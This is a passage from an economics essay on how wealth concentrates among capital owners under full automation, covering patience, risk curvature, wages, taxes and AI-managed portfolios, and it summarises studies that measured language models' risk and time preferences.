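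In the coin example, after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, an extra dollar is worth about 730 million times as much to the investor who expects 60 percent heads as to the accurate one. With a curvature of 1, the accurate investor consumes 730 million times as much as the other. With a curvature of 20, the accurate investor consumes only 2.8 times as much, and with a curvature of 200, only 11 percent more. If curvature rises fast enough as the economy grows, the gap in consumption can close even though the gap in beliefs widens forever.

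When output grows at a steady rate and the forecast error is constant, the dividing line is curvature that rises with the logarithm of consumption. In one family of preferences that Kogan and colleagues examine, the worse forecaster survives if curvature rises steadily, however slowly, but not if it is constant or falling. They call constant curvature a "knife-edge case". Yan's result therefore holds exactly under his assumption, but preferences very close to it can produce the opposite outcome.

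Rising curvature can undo inequality as well. Kogan and colleagues prove that if people share the same beliefs and preferences, and curvature rises without limit in a growing economy, their consumption shares become equal whatever their starting wealth. This happens because the richer owner is closer to having enough, and so spends more freely while the poorer one saves. If curvature is proportional to consumption, two such owners keep the same absolute difference in consumption forever. If they start out consuming 99 and 1 and the economy grows a hundredfold, they end at 5,049 and 4,951. This takes 230 years at 2 percent growth and 15 years at 30 percent.

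The evidence on whether curvature rises with wealth is thin. A 2008 study by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, cited by Cvitanić and colleagues, found that households do not change the fraction of wealth they put into risky assets as they become richer, which fits constant curvature. Richer Swedish households save a smaller fraction of their wealth, which would fit rising curvature, but wages could also produce this pattern. Neither finding covers people who become a hundred times richer within a few decades. If most of them ran out of things they wanted, the owners who did not would grow richer than the rest, and small differences in curvature today would be a bad guide to who those owners were.

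### Habits and comparison with others

People who judge their own consumption against a rising standard of living are harder to satisfy. In Muraviev's model, this standard follows the economy's past output, and a number β measures how much the owner cares about it. The owner's curvature in the index changes from γ to an effective value of

γ + (1 − γ) × β.

| Weight on the standard of living (β) | Effective curvature if γ = 3 | Effective curvature if γ = 2 | Effective curvature if γ = 0.5 |
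|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |

For owners with a curvature above 1, comparison lowers the index in a growing economy, because an extra dollar keeps its value to someone who wants to keep up as everybody else becomes richer. Suppose two owners have the same discount rate and a curvature of 3, but the first has a β of 0.5 and the second does not compare. At 30 percent growth, the first owner's index is 30 points lower. The second owner's share shrinks by 10 percent a year and falls to a hundredth of its initial size in 46 years. At 2 percent growth, that fall takes about 690 years.

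If β is above 1, the ranking by curvature reverses, and the owner with the highest γ wins. This result is hard to apply to an automated economy. An owner with a γ of 3 and a β of 2 who dominated an economy growing 30 percent a year would accept an interest rate 30 percentage points below their discount rate, which makes no sense if machines earn high returns. Moderate comparison is more plausible, but it also requires that people compare themselves with the economy as a whole. A rich family that looks only at its own past or its neighbours would have a different standard.

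Kogan and colleagues found that when investors have habits, the worse forecaster still vanishes as long as curvature stays within limits. To find an exception, they gave both investors a curvature that rises when output jumps above its level in the previous period. The worse forecaster loses everything if growth is always moderate, but survives if enormous jumps are common enough to keep curvature rising sharply. Their example needs jumps so large and frequent that average growth is infinite, so in practice habits of this kind don't change their main result.

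### When growth ends

Growth of 30 percent a year would multiply output about 3 million times in 50 years and about 10^65 times in 500. Output can become more valuable without using more matter or energy, but it is hard to see how any economy could grow this fast for many centuries. If physical limits eventually hold output constant, g is zero and the curvature term disappears from the index, leaving only the discount rate and the belief error, as in the bounded economy of Blume and Easley.

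The owners who gain during fast growth may start to lose ground once it ends. Suppose A has a discount rate of 0 and a curvature of 2, while B has a discount rate of 2 percent and a curvature of 1. They start out consuming the same amount in an economy that grows 30 percent a year for 50 years and then stops growing, as both expect. By the end of the fast growth, B consumes about 1,550 times as much as A. The return then falls from about 32 percent to about 2 percent, and A begins to catch up because A does not discount the future. But with a curvature of 2, A's consumption rises by only 1 percent a year. A draws level with B 700 years after growth stops and consumes 99 percent of the total about 960 years after growth stops.

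Half a century of fast growth can therefore decide who owns most of the capital for most of the following millennium, even though A, which is more patient, eventually overtakes B. A starts gaining on B as soon as growth falls below 2 percent, and gains faster if output shrinks. If output fell by 1 percent a year, A's index would be −2 percent and B's 1 percent, so A would gain on B by 1.5 percent a year, compared with 1 percent at zero growth.

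## What slows or stops selection, and what automation removes

Investors whose wealth grows one or two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's need centuries to come to own most of the capital, and few fortunes have grown undisturbed for that long. Lenders refuse to let people bet everything they have, people who lose their savings rebuild them from wages, heirs divide estates, new companies make outsiders rich, and governments collect taxes. Full automation would take away most wages, and several of the other obstacles also depend on wages.

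### Why mistaken investors can survive

In complete markets people can sell claims on all their future wages, so a mistaken investor can lose those wages as well as any savings. Suppose B owns $100,000 of shares and will earn $50,000 a year forever, which is worth $1 million today at a 5 percent interest rate. B is certain that a coin will land heads and bets the full $1.1 million. If it lands tails, B loses the shares and all future wages. If lenders accept only the shares as security, B loses at most $100,000 and can save from next year's wages to bet again.

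Cao (2014), in *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity*, models optimists and investors with correct beliefs, all equally patient, who trade a single asset with an uncertain dividend. They can borrow only against the asset, and nobody can bet on a fall in its price. Borrowers who do not repay lose the asset but keep their wages. Cao proves that everybody's consumption then stays above some positive level forever, however wrong their beliefs are.

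The proof starts from the fact that everybody can walk away from their debts and live on their wages, so nobody accepts a plan that looks worse than that. The prospect of high consumption later can make up for low consumption now only to a limited extent, because nobody can consume more than the whole economy produces. With logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.96, an investor whose wages never fall below a fraction w of the largest possible output always consumes at least a fraction w^25 of that output. If w is 90 percent, this floor is 7 percent. If w is 50 percent, it is about 3 parts in 100 million, because an optimist may choose to consume almost nothing in order to speculate. If wages disappear, the floor is zero, and the proof no longer guarantees anyone any consumption.

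How much the optimists own depends on what they can trade. In Cao's numerical example, if nobody can borrow, the optimists put off consumption to keep buying the asset. This drives up its price, and the investors with correct beliefs cannot profit from the mistake. If people can borrow against the asset, the optimists do so and end up with little financial wealth. A ban on borrowing would therefore make the optimists richer in the long run and prices more volatile. Cao finds that the optimists prosper in this way only if they have income from outside the asset, such as wages.

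Mistaken investors can gain ground even when they can borrow against future wages. Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, compare a group that knows how incomes behave with a group that is still learning. The learners lose wealth in complete markets but gain it when some claims are missing. Cao attributes this to precautionary saving. People who cannot buy insurance against a bad year save for it instead, and those who exaggerate the danger save most.

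Borrowing limits still protect investors who have recursive preferences. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, simulates investors whose moods swing but whose beliefs match the data in the long run. They survive when they can borrow only against an asset. Investors who are unwilling to postpone consumption lose more wealth than the others, but only if they can borrow.

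Cheap automated contracts could fill many of the gaps in today's markets, but governments might have reason to prevent this. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes two people with logarithmic utility who expect opposite outcomes, each with 60 percent confidence. In complete markets, each consumes 60 percent of output if they are right and 40 percent if they are wrong. Each accepts this bet only because they think the other is mistaken. If the true odds lie between 45 and 55 percent, an even split would be better for both. In the paper's simulations, markets with borrowing limits or trading costs do better than complete markets for a wide range of true odds.

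### Patient people without shares

Many people own no shares and earn only interest. *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities* (Kwon and Larsen, 2025) studies two investors with the same curvature, γ, below 1. One can trade shares, and the other can only lend. If they are equally patient, the lender vanishes, because only the shareholder earns the reward for risk. Both survive if the lender's discount rate is lower than the shareholder's by between ½γ²σ² and ½γσ², where σ is the volatility of output.

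With a curvature of one half and a volatility of 20 percent, this range runs from 0.5 to 1 percentage point. A lender with a discount rate of 4 percent and a shareholder with a rate of 4.75 percent would then both keep a lasting share of the wealth. With a volatility of 3 percent, the range is only about 0.01 to 0.02 points, because the reward for risk is much smaller. Exclusion from the stock market can therefore stop the more patient investor from taking over.

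Fast growth can remove this kind of coexistence. Kwon and Larsen also examine an earlier model in which the two investors are equally patient, the lender has a curvature of 1 and the shareholder a lower one. If the shareholder's curvature is one half, both survive only if average growth is less than a quarter of the square of volatility. At a volatility of 20 percent, growth has to stay below 1 percent a year. If growth were 30 percent, volatility would have to exceed about 110 percent for both to survive. As with the survival index, fast growth favours the owner with the lower curvature.

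### Whether wages would last

Wages limit how much richer patient people become than others. The household in the earlier example, which consumes 6 percent of its wealth a year, ends up with wealth equal to about 3.3 years' wages. An otherwise identical household that consumes 4 percent ends up with 10 years' wages, so it stays three times as rich. If wages then disappeared, the ratio of their wealth would reach 99 to 1 in about 175 years.

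Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which Trammell wrote for that research organisation, considers whether wages could stay important after machines can do everything people can. Some goods, such as a concert, are valuable partly because people provide them. Trammell illustrates their importance with a formula for wellbeing,

wellbeing = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human work. Machines can provide up to 10 units of wellbeing and people at most 1, so this buyer does not care much about the human touch. But prices follow the value of one more unit, and one more machine-made good soon becomes almost worthless. With L fixed at 1, human work takes 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The same happens whenever each doubling of machine-made goods eventually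 cuts the value of another unit by more than half.

Trammell thinks standard models miss this possibility because they treat consumption and machines as one kind of output. In those models, the labour share stays high only if building machines also requires people. Most models also assume that people divide their spending in the same proportions at every income. In his example, the poor buy no human work, while the rich spend up to about five-sixths of their budget on it.

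He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths and patented products. In the United States, mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of output, about twice the wage bill in arts, entertainment and recreation. Spending on armies, lawsuits and marketing can stay valuable at any level because people care about having more than their rivals. Some owners may never run out of uses for capital. A donor who values each additional happy artificial mind as much as the last could drive capital's share to one by accumulating enough.

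His argument about time seems stronger. Watching a live performer takes time away from other entertainment, so if machines make the alternatives good enough, people may turn down the performer even when the ticket is free. This argument is weaker for a handmade table, which takes no more of its owner's time than a factory-made one.

Selection would limit wages even if owners consumed nothing but human work. Under full automation, machines build the machines, so people earn only from what owners consume. At a return of 30 percent, the patient owner with logarithmic utility in the earlier example consumes about 3 percent of income. Once such owners held nearly everything, wages could not exceed about 3 percent of their income.

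The economist Brian Albrecht questions whether the economy would get that far. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share of income reaches zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital grows forever relative to labour. For capital to keep growing in this way, its return must always exceed the return savers demand plus the yearly loss in the value of machines, however much capital there is. But the fast progress that makes machines good substitutes for people also increases that yearly loss, because it makes older machines obsolete.

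How fast machines lose value can determine whether capital stops accumulating. In the earlier formula for output, with an elasticity of substitution of two, the return before depreciation never falls below 16 percent. If savers want 4 percent and machines lose 10 percent of their value a year, the required return is only 14 percent, so capital keeps growing without limit. If machines lose 20 percent a year, the required return is 24 percent, and accumulation stops when capital reaches nine times its starting level. Capital then earns 67 percent of income and labour 33 percent, which leaves wages large enough to steady most households' wealth.

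Albrecht's objection is a good reason to doubt a smooth path to a zero labour share, but it is weaker once machines can build machines cheaply, as he partly acknowledges. If the cost of a machine halved, each dollar would buy twice as many machines, and the lower limit on the return would rise from 16 to 32 percent, enough to keep capital growing even with rapid obsolescence. His argument is mainly about how long the transition to full automation takes and whether it stops partway.

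### Death, heirs and squandered fortunes

Dissipation is a general name for events that break up fortunes, such as spending sprees, division among heirs, war and taxes. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll and colleagues include it as a random event that takes away all of a household's assets and leaves only its wages. Without it, their model does not determine how wealth is distributed among households with the same preferences. With it, the distribution settles down, and the return on wealth becomes

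return = ρ + p × γ × capital share,

where ρ is the discount rate, p is the yearly chance of losing everything, γ is curvature, and the capital share excludes the income needed to replace worn-out equipment. Households that keep their assets have to save enough to replace what others lose. If wages are a large part of everybody's resources, the losses are small relative to the total, and the surviving fortunes grow slowly. If income comes mostly from capital, they have to grow faster.

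The table shows what this means when the yearly chance of losing everything is 2 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent and curvature is 2. Wealth here includes the present value of future wages.

| Capital share | Return on wealth | Growth of surviving fortunes | Wealth share of the richest 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 80% | 6.2% | 1.6% | 40% |
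| 95% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 79% |

The chance of losing a fortune is the same in every row, so such losses limit concentration less as automation advances. All these households are equally patient and earn the same return, so the richest are those that have gone longest without a loss.

A household that loses its assets in this model can start again by saving from its wages. Without wages it never recovers, so random losses reduce the number of owners instead of spreading wealth around. If 2 percent of owners lose their assets each year, only one in a hundred of the original owners is left after 230 years. The money a ruined family wasted went to whoever sold it goods and services. Some of that money becomes wages if workers provide those goods and services, but in a fully automated economy it goes to the people who own the machines.

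Dissipation slows selection between groups only if it takes a larger share of the winning group's wealth than of the others'. Suppose thrifty families' wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than other families' wealth. Over a 30-year generation, their relative wealth multiplies by 1.8. To cancel this, heirs who lose everything would have to receive 45 percent of the thrifty families' wealth each generation, while other families lost nothing. If both groups lose a tenth of their wealth to reckless heirs, the thrifty families' relative wealth grows as fast as before.

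When two people who each inherited a fortune have two children together, each child inherits the average of the parents' fortunes, so division among heirs does not shrink them. If rich couples have three children and everybody else has two, each rich heir's wealth falls by a third per generation relative to other people's, or about 1.4 percent a year. That would cancel more than half of a thrifty person's advantage of 2 percentage points a year, but it would not reduce what thrifty families own together. If the children are as thrifty as their parents, thrifty people still end up with most of the wealth, spread over more of them. Selection slows most when children do not take after their parents, though trusts that bind heirs could weaken this effect.

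If owners reinvest a fixed fraction of a very high return, differences in their growth rates would outweigh both problems. In the earlier example with a 30 percent return, one owner's wealth grows 12 percentage points a year faster than the other's, which multiplies their relative wealth by 37 in one generation. At that rate, having a third child hardly matters. Longer lives would also postpone the division of estates.

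### New companies and unequal returns

Successful founders join the rich from outside, so the group that dominates among existing owners does not end up with all the wealth. Suppose patient owners' wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, but new founders receive 1 percent of all wealth each year, and only one in ten founders is patient. Patient owners then end up with 59 percent of the wealth instead of nearly all of it. If founders receive only 0.2 percent a year, patient owners end up with 91 percent.

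Full automation would probably reduce this inflow. People without savings can start a company today because they contribute ideas and unpaid work in return for a stake. If machines supply both, an investor has little reason to give a large stake to a founder without money. A newcomer could still get lucky with a small investment, but would first need some capital, and someone with a hundred times as much could make the same investment on a larger scale.

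New companies do not necessarily reduce the concentration of wealth today. *Household Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (2026) attributes changes in wealth at the top to unequal access to the profits of private innovation rather than to average returns on capital. In a simulation that keeps the private share at its 1979 level, the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent rises by only about 4 percentage points. Whether entrepreneurship slows selection therefore depends on who can own shares in the new companies. If the owners of existing fortunes buy most of the shares before the public can, new companies make them richer.

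When returns differ between owners, luck can also hide differences in patience. Suppose two owners each hold a single company with a volatility of 20 percent, and the two companies' returns are unrelated. If the patient owner's wealth grows 2 points a year faster on average, that owner has only a 69 percent chance of being ahead after 50 years and an 86 percent chance after 230 years. Among thousands of such owners, the luck averages out, and the patient group gains about as fast as it would without luck.

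In Moll and colleagues' basic model, top wealth inequality is only 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the most extreme concentration, while the measured figure is about 0.7. Adding risky investments, which give investors unequal returns, lets the model reach this level and makes families move in and out of the top more quickly. They estimate that the return on investors' wealth, adjusted for economic growth, rose by 0.7 to 2 percentage points between 1980 and 2007, although interest rates on safe bonds fell. In their calibration, automation of routine jobs explains about three-quarters of the rise in income inequality at the very top.

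These results suggest that random returns and losses keep changing who the wealthiest owners are, while automation raises how much the wealthiest own. This turnover would continue in a fully automated economy if owners kept large stakes in single companies. An owner who spreads wealth across the whole market avoids most of the random gains and losses that cause it.

### Taxes and minimum spending

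A tax that takes the same fraction of every fortune does not affect selection, because it lowers all growth rates equally. To stop a patient owner from gaining, the government has to tax that owner more heavily than the others. If the earlier owners with discount rates of 1 and 3 percent both have logarithmic utility, each consumes the same fraction of wealth with or without the tax, so the patient owner has to pay an extra 2 percent of wealth each year. The table shows the equivalent tax on income and the case of owners who save fixed fractions of their income before tax.

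| Return | What stays fixed | Gap in wealth growth | Extra tax on wealth | Same tax as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fraction of wealth consumed | 2 points | 2% | 40% |
| 30% | Fraction of wealth consumed | 2 points | 2% | 6.7% |
| 30% | Fraction of income saved (80% and 40%) | 12 points | 12% | 40% |

Other kinds of owner respond to the tax by changing how much they spend. An owner with a curvature of 2 spends less when taxed, so each percentage point of tax lowers the growth of their wealth by only half a point. Cancelling a 2-point gap in growth then takes an extra tax of 4 percent of wealth.

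A wealth tax whose rate rises with wealth can stop patient owners from gaining on others. Governments can apply it without knowing who is patient, because it depends only on wealth, which they can observe. Suppose the rate rises by one percentage point each time a fortune doubles. With logarithmic utility, a patient owner's fortune that would otherwise grow 2 percentage points a year faster than a less patient owner's stops gaining once it is four times as large. The ratio then stays at four for as long as the tax remains in place.

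An inheritance tax has to offset a whole generation's difference in growth in one payment. If a generation lasts 30 years, the tax would have to take 45 percent of the patient family's estate, and nothing from the other family's, to offset a 2-point gap in annual growth. To offset a 12-point gap, it would have to take 97 percent.

A minimum spending rule would directly limit the advantage of patience. If every owner had to spend at least 3 percent of their wealth a year, an owner with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1 percent would lose their advantage over one with a rate of 3 percent. American foundations already have to meet a minimum, but private owners do not. The rule would not affect owners who save 80 percent of a 30 percent return, because they already spend 6 percent of their wealth. It would also need a strict definition of spending, or owners could meet it by paying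 money into a fund for their heirs.

Trammell and Patel, as Albrecht quotes them, call a global progressive capital tax "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers as long as labour matters. In the economy where capital stops growing at nine times its starting level, savers still want 4 percent after tax, so a 2 percent tax on capital raises the return that investments must earn from 24 to 26 percent. The capital stock ends up 36 percent smaller and wages 13 percent lower. The tax raises less than workers lose, so giving them all the revenue would not fully compensate them.

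This objection no longer holds when wages are negligible, but by then capital may be harder to tax. A factory today needs workers, suppliers and customers nearby, which makes it costly to move. Albrecht lists mobility as one possible meaning of "robots building robots", since machines that could work anywhere under remote control would go wherever returns were highest. An owner who moves a fortune away from a 2 percent tax has 82 percent more after 30 years than one who stays, so moving is worthwhile even if it costs a large part of the fortune.

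In an ordinary economy, when a tax drives capital out of a country, the remaining machines become scarcer and earn more, until investors are willing to stay despite the tax. Under full automation the return no longer falls as capital accumulates, so it would not rise as capital leaves. A country that taxed capital 2 percentage points more heavily than its neighbours could lose nearly all its mobile machines, which is why Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global. Each country would still gain by staying out of a global agreement and attracting the capital that fled the others.

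Land, mineral deposits and sites with cheap energy cannot move, so one country could keep taxing them. It could also tax its residents on everything they own, wherever the machines are. That would work only if other governments shared information about ownership and if rich residents could not escape the tax by leaving, which depends on who controls those governments.

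## What AI-managed portfolios change

In an AI-managed portfolio, the owner keeps the capital, but an AI system decides what to buy and perhaps how much to pay out. Such systems could strengthen market selection by carrying out each owner's wishes consistently, or weaken it by giving everyone similar portfolios.

### A formula for the speed of selection

Take a trait z, such as the discount rate, and average it over all owners, counting each in proportion to their wealth share s. If an owner's wealth grows at rate g, their share changes by s × (g − average growth) a year. Multiplying each change by that owner's z and adding up gives a covariance:

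yearly change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with wealth growth,

where the covariance also weights owners by wealth. George Price published the same formula for natural selection in 1970.

At a 5 percent return, the wealth of the earlier owners with discount rates of 1 and 3 percent grows by 4 and 2 percent a year. If their fortunes start out equal, the patient owner's discount rate is one percentage point below the average and their wealth grows one point faster than the average. The reverse is true for the impatient owner. The covariance between discount rate and growth rate is −0.01 × 0.01, so the average discount rate at first falls by 0.01 percentage points a year.

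The covariance between a trait and growth equals the trait's variance times the effect of one extra unit of the trait on growth. AI managers can therefore change the speed of selection by making owners more or less alike in the trait, or by changing how much it affects growth. If owners' traits also change, for example because heirs are less patient than their parents, the average of those changes is added to the effect of selection.

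### When everybody has the same forecasts

If all owners invest on the same forecast, their beliefs are equally accurate, so wealth stops shifting toward those who forecast better. This is true even if the forecast is wrong, because a mistaken investor loses wealth only to somebody who takes the other side of the bet, and with a single forecast nobody does. Wrong prices could then last indefinitely.

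Owners would then differ in the survival index only through their discount rate and curvature. Selection for patience would not necessarily speed up, and it would slow down if patient owners used to be the better forecasters. Suppose the impatient owner in the example also made forecasting errors that reduced growth by one point a year. The gap between the two owners would be 3 points, and equal fortunes would reach 99 to 1 after about 150 years. Once both have the same adviser, the gap is 2 points and the same shift takes 230 years. This case is plausible because educated households tend to be more patient and may well forecast better too.

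### Competition between learning algorithms

Owners might instead use advisers that learn in different ways. Easley and colleagues compare two kinds in a market for Arrow securities. One is the Bayesian learner with a list of possible odds. The other is a no-regret algorithm, which needs no such list and adjusts its portfolio after each round so that its average result approaches that of the best fixed portfolio.

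Regret is the logarithm of what the best fixed portfolio, picked with hindsight, would have earned, minus the logarithm of what the investor earned. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 52 times in 100 tosses. The best fixed portfolio would have put 52 percent on heads. An investor who put 50 percent on heads has a regret of 0.08, and one who put 60 percent has 1.31. Easley and colleagues prove that the logarithm of two investors' wealth ratio changes by exactly the difference between their regrets. Here the difference is 1.23, so the ratio of the first investor's wealth to the second's has grown 3.4-fold.

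An investor therefore survives only if their regret stays within a fixed distance of every competitor's. Even an investor who knows the odds has some regret, because luck makes another portfolio look better afterwards. With two possible outcomes, that regret averages only about 0.5, however long the game lasts, and a Bayesian whose list includes the true odds stays close to that figure. Standard no-regret algorithms guarantee only that total regret grows no faster than the logarithm, or the square root, of the number of rounds. Their regret per round shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing, and if it does, their share of wealth falls towards zero when they compete with the Bayesian.

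The table shows typical results for a fair coin, with the two algorithms' regret set to the largest value the guarantee allows. Their actual regret may be smaller.

| Investor | Regret after 10,000 tosses | Wealth relative to someone who knows the odds | The same after 1 million tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian with three options, one of them true | at most 1.6 | at least 33% | at least 33% |
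| Always believes 51% | 2.5 | 14% | practically nothing |
| Algorithm with logarithmic regret | 9.2 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| Algorithm with square-root regret | 100 | practically nothing | practically nothing |

The algorithm with logarithmic regret loses less than a tenth of a percent per toss, yet ends up with almost none of the wealth. The investor who always believes the probability is 51 percent stays ahead of it for about 52,000 tosses, which is about two centuries at one bet per trading day, or half a year at one bet per minute of trading.

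Bayesian learning is powerful but fragile. A Bayesian investor whose list of possible odds leaves out the true ones keeps losing at a constant rate, so any no-regret algorithm eventually drives it out. Easley and colleagues also prove that a Bayesian with the right list never settles on the true odds if it randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or too little weight, even if these errors average zero. An error of size η multiplies the weight of old evidence by 1 − η or 1 + η. One error of each kind multiplies it by 1 − η², which is less than 1, so old evidence fades and the learner can never become certain.

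The harm depends on the size of the errors. With errors of 1 percent, evidence takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its weight. That is far more rounds than anybody needs to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60 percent of the time, so errors this small ruin the Bayesian in theory, but too slowly to matter. With errors of 20 percent, evidence loses half its weight in 34 rounds, and 34 tosses typically favour the true odds by only two to one.

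In one of their simulations, an event had a 70 percent chance of happening. The Bayesian considered only probabilities of 30, 80 and 90 percent, so its list left out the true one. Its rival, UCB, could choose among 30, 70 and 90 percent. UCB is a no-regret algorithm that keeps testing its options and favours those that may still turn out best. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half of the time. In the second half of a million-round run, UCB held almost all the wealth almost all the time. When both had the same list and it included the true probability, the Bayesian drove UCB out.

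Two Bayesian learners can both keep a share of the wealth if each has the truth among its options, but an early lead lasts. In another simulation, one Bayesian had three options and the other had the same three plus a fourth. The first gave the truth a starting weight of a third and the second gave it a quarter, so their wealth settles at a ratio of 4 to 3 in favor of the first. Two UCB learners with the same lists of options ended up with roughly equal wealth.

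Bayesians also react slowly when the odds change. After 1,000 rounds in which an event has a 60 percent chance, a Bayesian who also considers 40 percent needs about 1,000 more rounds to notice a change to 40 percent. Easley and colleagues suggest adding a small amount, 1/t² after round t, to the weight on each probability the Bayesian considers, which cuts the delay to about 170 rounds. They also suggest running a no-regret algorithm in parallel and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

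Unlike the learners in these models, owners can change their adviser. Once everyone has copied the best method, it no longer moves wealth between owners, but those who copied it late do not get back what they lost. Selection between algorithms would therefore mostly reward the people who had the best ones first.

### Faithful execution makes traits last

People often break their own plans, and their heirs may have different ones. An AI manager that follows written instructions for generations would remove many of these lapses. Suppose the wealth of thrifty families grows 2 percentage points a year faster than that of other families, and that in each 30-year generation a fraction h of the difference in thrift remains. The logarithm of their relative wealth then rises in total by

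0.02 × 30 × (1 + h + h² + ...) = 0.6/(1 − h).

| Fraction of the difference that remains each generation | Thrifty families' final share, starting from half |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.8% |

Doubling the initial gap to 4 points would raise the second figure from 77 to 92 percent. Raising the fraction that remains from 50 to 90 percent has a larger effect. If AI managers make owners' plans even moderately more durable, they could greatly change the final distribution.

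Language models can already follow a stated preference fairly well. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, told 15 models that a user wanted choices consistent with a particular interest rate. It then had them choose between money now and money later, with amounts that were nearly equal in value at that rate. The models chose correctly 94 to 100 percent of the time. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) retrained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices matched the target closely.

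Managing a person's finances over a lifetime is harder. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 Americans to write requests for advice on spending and investing, and kept 952 of them. They simulated people who followed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year, in an economy with American wages, taxes and asset returns. When they sent the same request five times, the recommended share of wealth in equities typically varied by 6.5 percentage points. GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing, so the simulated portfolios became riskier after share prices rose. These portfolios showed about twice as much inertia as those of real households, and a more detailed prompt did not fix this.

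Buchanan and Foster point out that an owner's instructions also cannot specify what the owner would want in every unforeseen decision. When the instructions don't cover a decision, the model relies on its own preferences.

### How much risk the models take

Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models pairs of portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and had them pick one. They then fitted the rule

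value = expected return − β × (variance + square of expected return),

with returns in percent. Since a return x adds about x − x²/2 to the logarithm of wealth, an investor who follows the Kelly rule has a β of about 0.005. The models' values ran from 0.003 to 0.011, and two of them, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, came out at 0.005. All twelve were averse to risk, and most were not far from the Kelly rule.

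These differences could matter to clients. The risky asset in the earlier example pays 5 points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20 percent. With that asset, a β of 0.005 gives growth 3.1 points above the safe rate, and a β of 0.011 gives about 2.1. The choice of model would matter as much here as a one-point difference in patience. However, the models' preferences were not entirely stable. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than another often changed how strongly they preferred one of the first two to the other.

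*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models tend to maximise the expected amount of money. The study offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of paying 50% more or 50% less than its average. The table shows roughly what share of the average payoff four models gave up to avoid the risk. The last column gives the curvature that would explain the choice at $10 million if the owner had no other wealth.

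| Model | Gave up at $10 | Gave up at $10 million | Implied curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |

Being neutral about $10 and cautious about $10 million is sensible. A Kelly investor with a few thousand dollars would value the small gamble at almost its average, while an investor who had to stake everything on the large gamble would give up 13 percent of its average. Giving up 5 percent on a $10 gamble is harder to justify, since a Kelly investor would do so only with total wealth of about $15. Turning down many small favourable bets slows the growth of wealth. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even chances, so their results don't show how models would treat a small risk of losing everything.

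Many models are more cautious with other people's money than with their own. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would give up an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing for as little as 9.6 guaranteed tokens when it played for itself, and 7.8 when it played for a person. For Claude Opus 5, the amounts were 9.1 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models showed no clear difference. The models that were more cautious for a person relied on a guess about what people want, and they would be just as cautious for a client who wanted to take risks.

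Such lotteries may be a poor guide to how a model would handle a fortune. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models with lotteries, questionnaires and requests for advice, and kept the 29 that answered consistently enough. The advice concerned 508 dilemmas that 254 people had written about their own lives, such as whether to start a new career. Models whose questionnaire answers showed more willingness to take up risky activities also gave riskier advice, but their choices between lotteries did not predict their advice. The models were slightly more cautious than people on average, and differed less from one another than people do.

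### How patient the models are

*EconEvals* also asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum one month to five years later. The yearly interest rates that best fit their choices ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate was 4.9 percent for GPT-5 and 11.3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

These rates may not measure patience. Someone who can invest at 5 percent should take $100 now if waiting would earn them less than 5 percent, however much they care about the future. A model could also be copying people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model said that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate common among people in such experiments.

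In other tests, models' choices were less orderly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models tested, including some reasoning models, did not respond to rewards and delays as normal discounting predicts. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) estimated discounting from models' decisions to accept or reject job offers, and found that consistent preferences could not always explain the choices. They also found it harder to steer models towards chosen preferences in this task than in simpler ones. In *EconEvals*, however, more recent models were more consistent.

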